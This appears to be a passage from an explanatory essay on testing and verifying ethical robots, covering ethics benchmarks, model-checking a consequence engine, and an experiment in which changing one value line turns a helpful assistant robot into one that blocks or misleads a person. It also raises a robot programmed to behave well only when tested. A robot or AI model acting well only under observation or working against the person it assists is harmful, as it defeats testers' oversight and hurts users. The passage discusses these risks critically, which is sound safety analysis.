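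LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that an ethics benchmark is impossible. Anyone who builds one assumes that moral facts exist and that people can discover them, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Even if both are true, no set of test cases can include every rare situation. An error in an unfamiliar situation is more serious in a hospital, where it can kill a patient, than in chess, where it can lose a game.

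The argument about moral facts seems too strong for most practical purposes. A hospital can write down what it wants a robot to do when a resident falls, and test the robot against that, without claiming to have discovered an objective truth. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend talking about values instead of ethics and making clear whose values they are. They worry most about a company advertising a high score as evidence that its product is ethical.

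Their point about rare situations is harder to answer. Suppose a robot makes no mistakes in 1,000 realistic cases. Its true error rate could still be three in a thousand, because such a robot would pass the test without a mistake about 5% of the time. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 such decisions a day would make about 30 mistakes daily. A benchmark is therefore useful but not sufficient on its own. Tolmeijer and colleagues want each domain to have its own set of typical cases, with answers that experts in the domain agree on, and a robot that fails those cases is clearly not ready.

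### What a proof can show

A test covers only a sample of the situations a machine might meet, but a proof can cover all of them if someone can describe them precisely enough. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried the proof approach on Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and selects the safest for people. They used a model checker, a tool that checks every possible run of a program for violations of a stated property.

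One part of the work checked the engine by itself. The engine had to choose among four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four results: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 cases in all. The model checker confirmed that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It selects one that it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would either do that too or put the human in the hole or in a collision. The engine therefore always follows its intended order of priorities.

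The team also tested the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, one robot and two humans. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that no human fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. But it could not prove that the humans were always safe. One never fell in, while the other fell in 71.9% of the time.

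The robot's first move caused this. Nobody was in immediate danger at the start, so the robot went to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner. The hole then lay between it and the second human. Each of the robot's choices was correct by its priorities, but a person fell in nearly three times out of four. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot account for a harmless move now making a rescue impossible later.

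The proof about priorities also assumes that the engine's predictions are correct. If the simulator wrongly predicts that someone will stop at the edge of the hole, the engine will follow its priorities perfectly and let her fall. The proof does not show whether the priorities are good, either. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose them beforehand. If the team had ranked the robot's safety above the human's, the model checker could have proved just as rigorously that the robot saved itself first.

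The program they verified also differed from the one that drove the real robots. The real robots added up weighted scores for danger, distance to the goal and distance to the humans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that, for the verification, the researchers replaced this scoring with logical reasoning about how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. The two methods agree only if the weights are right. If preventing a fall is worth 10 points and each metre of progress is worth 1, a robot that adds up scores will let someone fall to gain 11 metres. Dennis and colleagues say that Winfield's team chose suitable weights, but the proof does not cover them. The University of Liverpool's *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2014), a note about the project, calls the work "only preliminary".

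For a machine that maximises expected value, the equivalent theorem would be that it always picks the option with the highest expected value according to its own figures. This is worth proving because programs have bugs, but the proof has the same limitation as marking a machine against its own theory. It may be more useful to prove properties that people want whatever their theory, such as that a robot never gives a drug without a prescription.

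### One change to what the robot values

The experiment behind Winfield's warning about ethical robots shows how much depends on the values assumed in such a proof. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, based it on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and the player loses money by choosing the wrong cup. One small humanoid robot stood in for a human player, who had to walk to one of two spots on the floor, one with a reward and the other with a penalty. A second robot, her assistant, knew which was which. It predicted where she was heading and compared five options: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot.

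The team ran three versions of the assistant that differed only in one line of code, which set whose result the assistant valued and how.

| What the assistant valued | She heads for the right spot | She heads for the wrong spot |
|---|---|---|
| Her success | It does nothing | It points to the right spot and she switches |
| Its own success | It walks to the right spot and blocks her | It walks to the right spot and she loses |
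| Her failure | It points to the wrong spot and she switches | It does nothing |

All three assistants predict equally well, so testing their predictions could not distinguish them. Watching a single round might not help either, because the helpful assistant and the aggressive one both do nothing in one of the two cases.

In any design that keeps its ethics in one value function, the rest of the machine works towards whatever that function contains. An attacker or a careless programmer can therefore change how the whole machine behaves by altering that function alone. Earlier test results no longer apply after such a change, so someone has to repeat the tests for each new version and confirm that the robots on the ward are running the tested version.

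A separate filter on the robot's actions would give some protection if the same attacker could not alter it as easily. But the filter would have to be broad, because if it only stopped the aggressive assistant from pointing to the wrong spot, the assistant could still walk to the right one and block the player. Vanderelst and Winfield also consider having robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and operate without explicit ethics if the check fails. They conclude that engineering alone cannot keep such robots secure.

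The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 revealed that the company had programmed cars to limit their emissions properly only during official tests. A dishonest manufacturer could similarly program a robot to act on good values only when it is being tested, so testers need access to the program and records of how the robot behaves at work.

### Questions for each step

Predictions are the easiest part to test fairly, because nobody needs a moral theory to count falls. Suppose a care robot estimates a one-in-ten chance of a fall on each of 1,000 mornings, and residents turn out to have fallen on 30 of them. Its estimate is more than three times too high. With the values in the phone-call example, it should have waited on those mornings instead of phoning. The other steps require more judgement, but a hospital can ask about each of them before it lets a machine make decisions:

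1. List the options: if every planned action is bad, can the machine still warn someone, ask a question or call for help?
2. Predict the outcomes: when the machine gives an event a 10% chance, does it happen about one time in ten among the people the machine will serve?
3. Value the outcomes: what matters to the people affected but has no number in the value function?
4. Add the values across people: do the same people lose every time the machine picks the highest total?
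5. Allow for risk: would the choice change if a rare disaster were ten times as likely as the machine estimates?
6. Choose an option: does the installed program always follow the rule that the testers approved?
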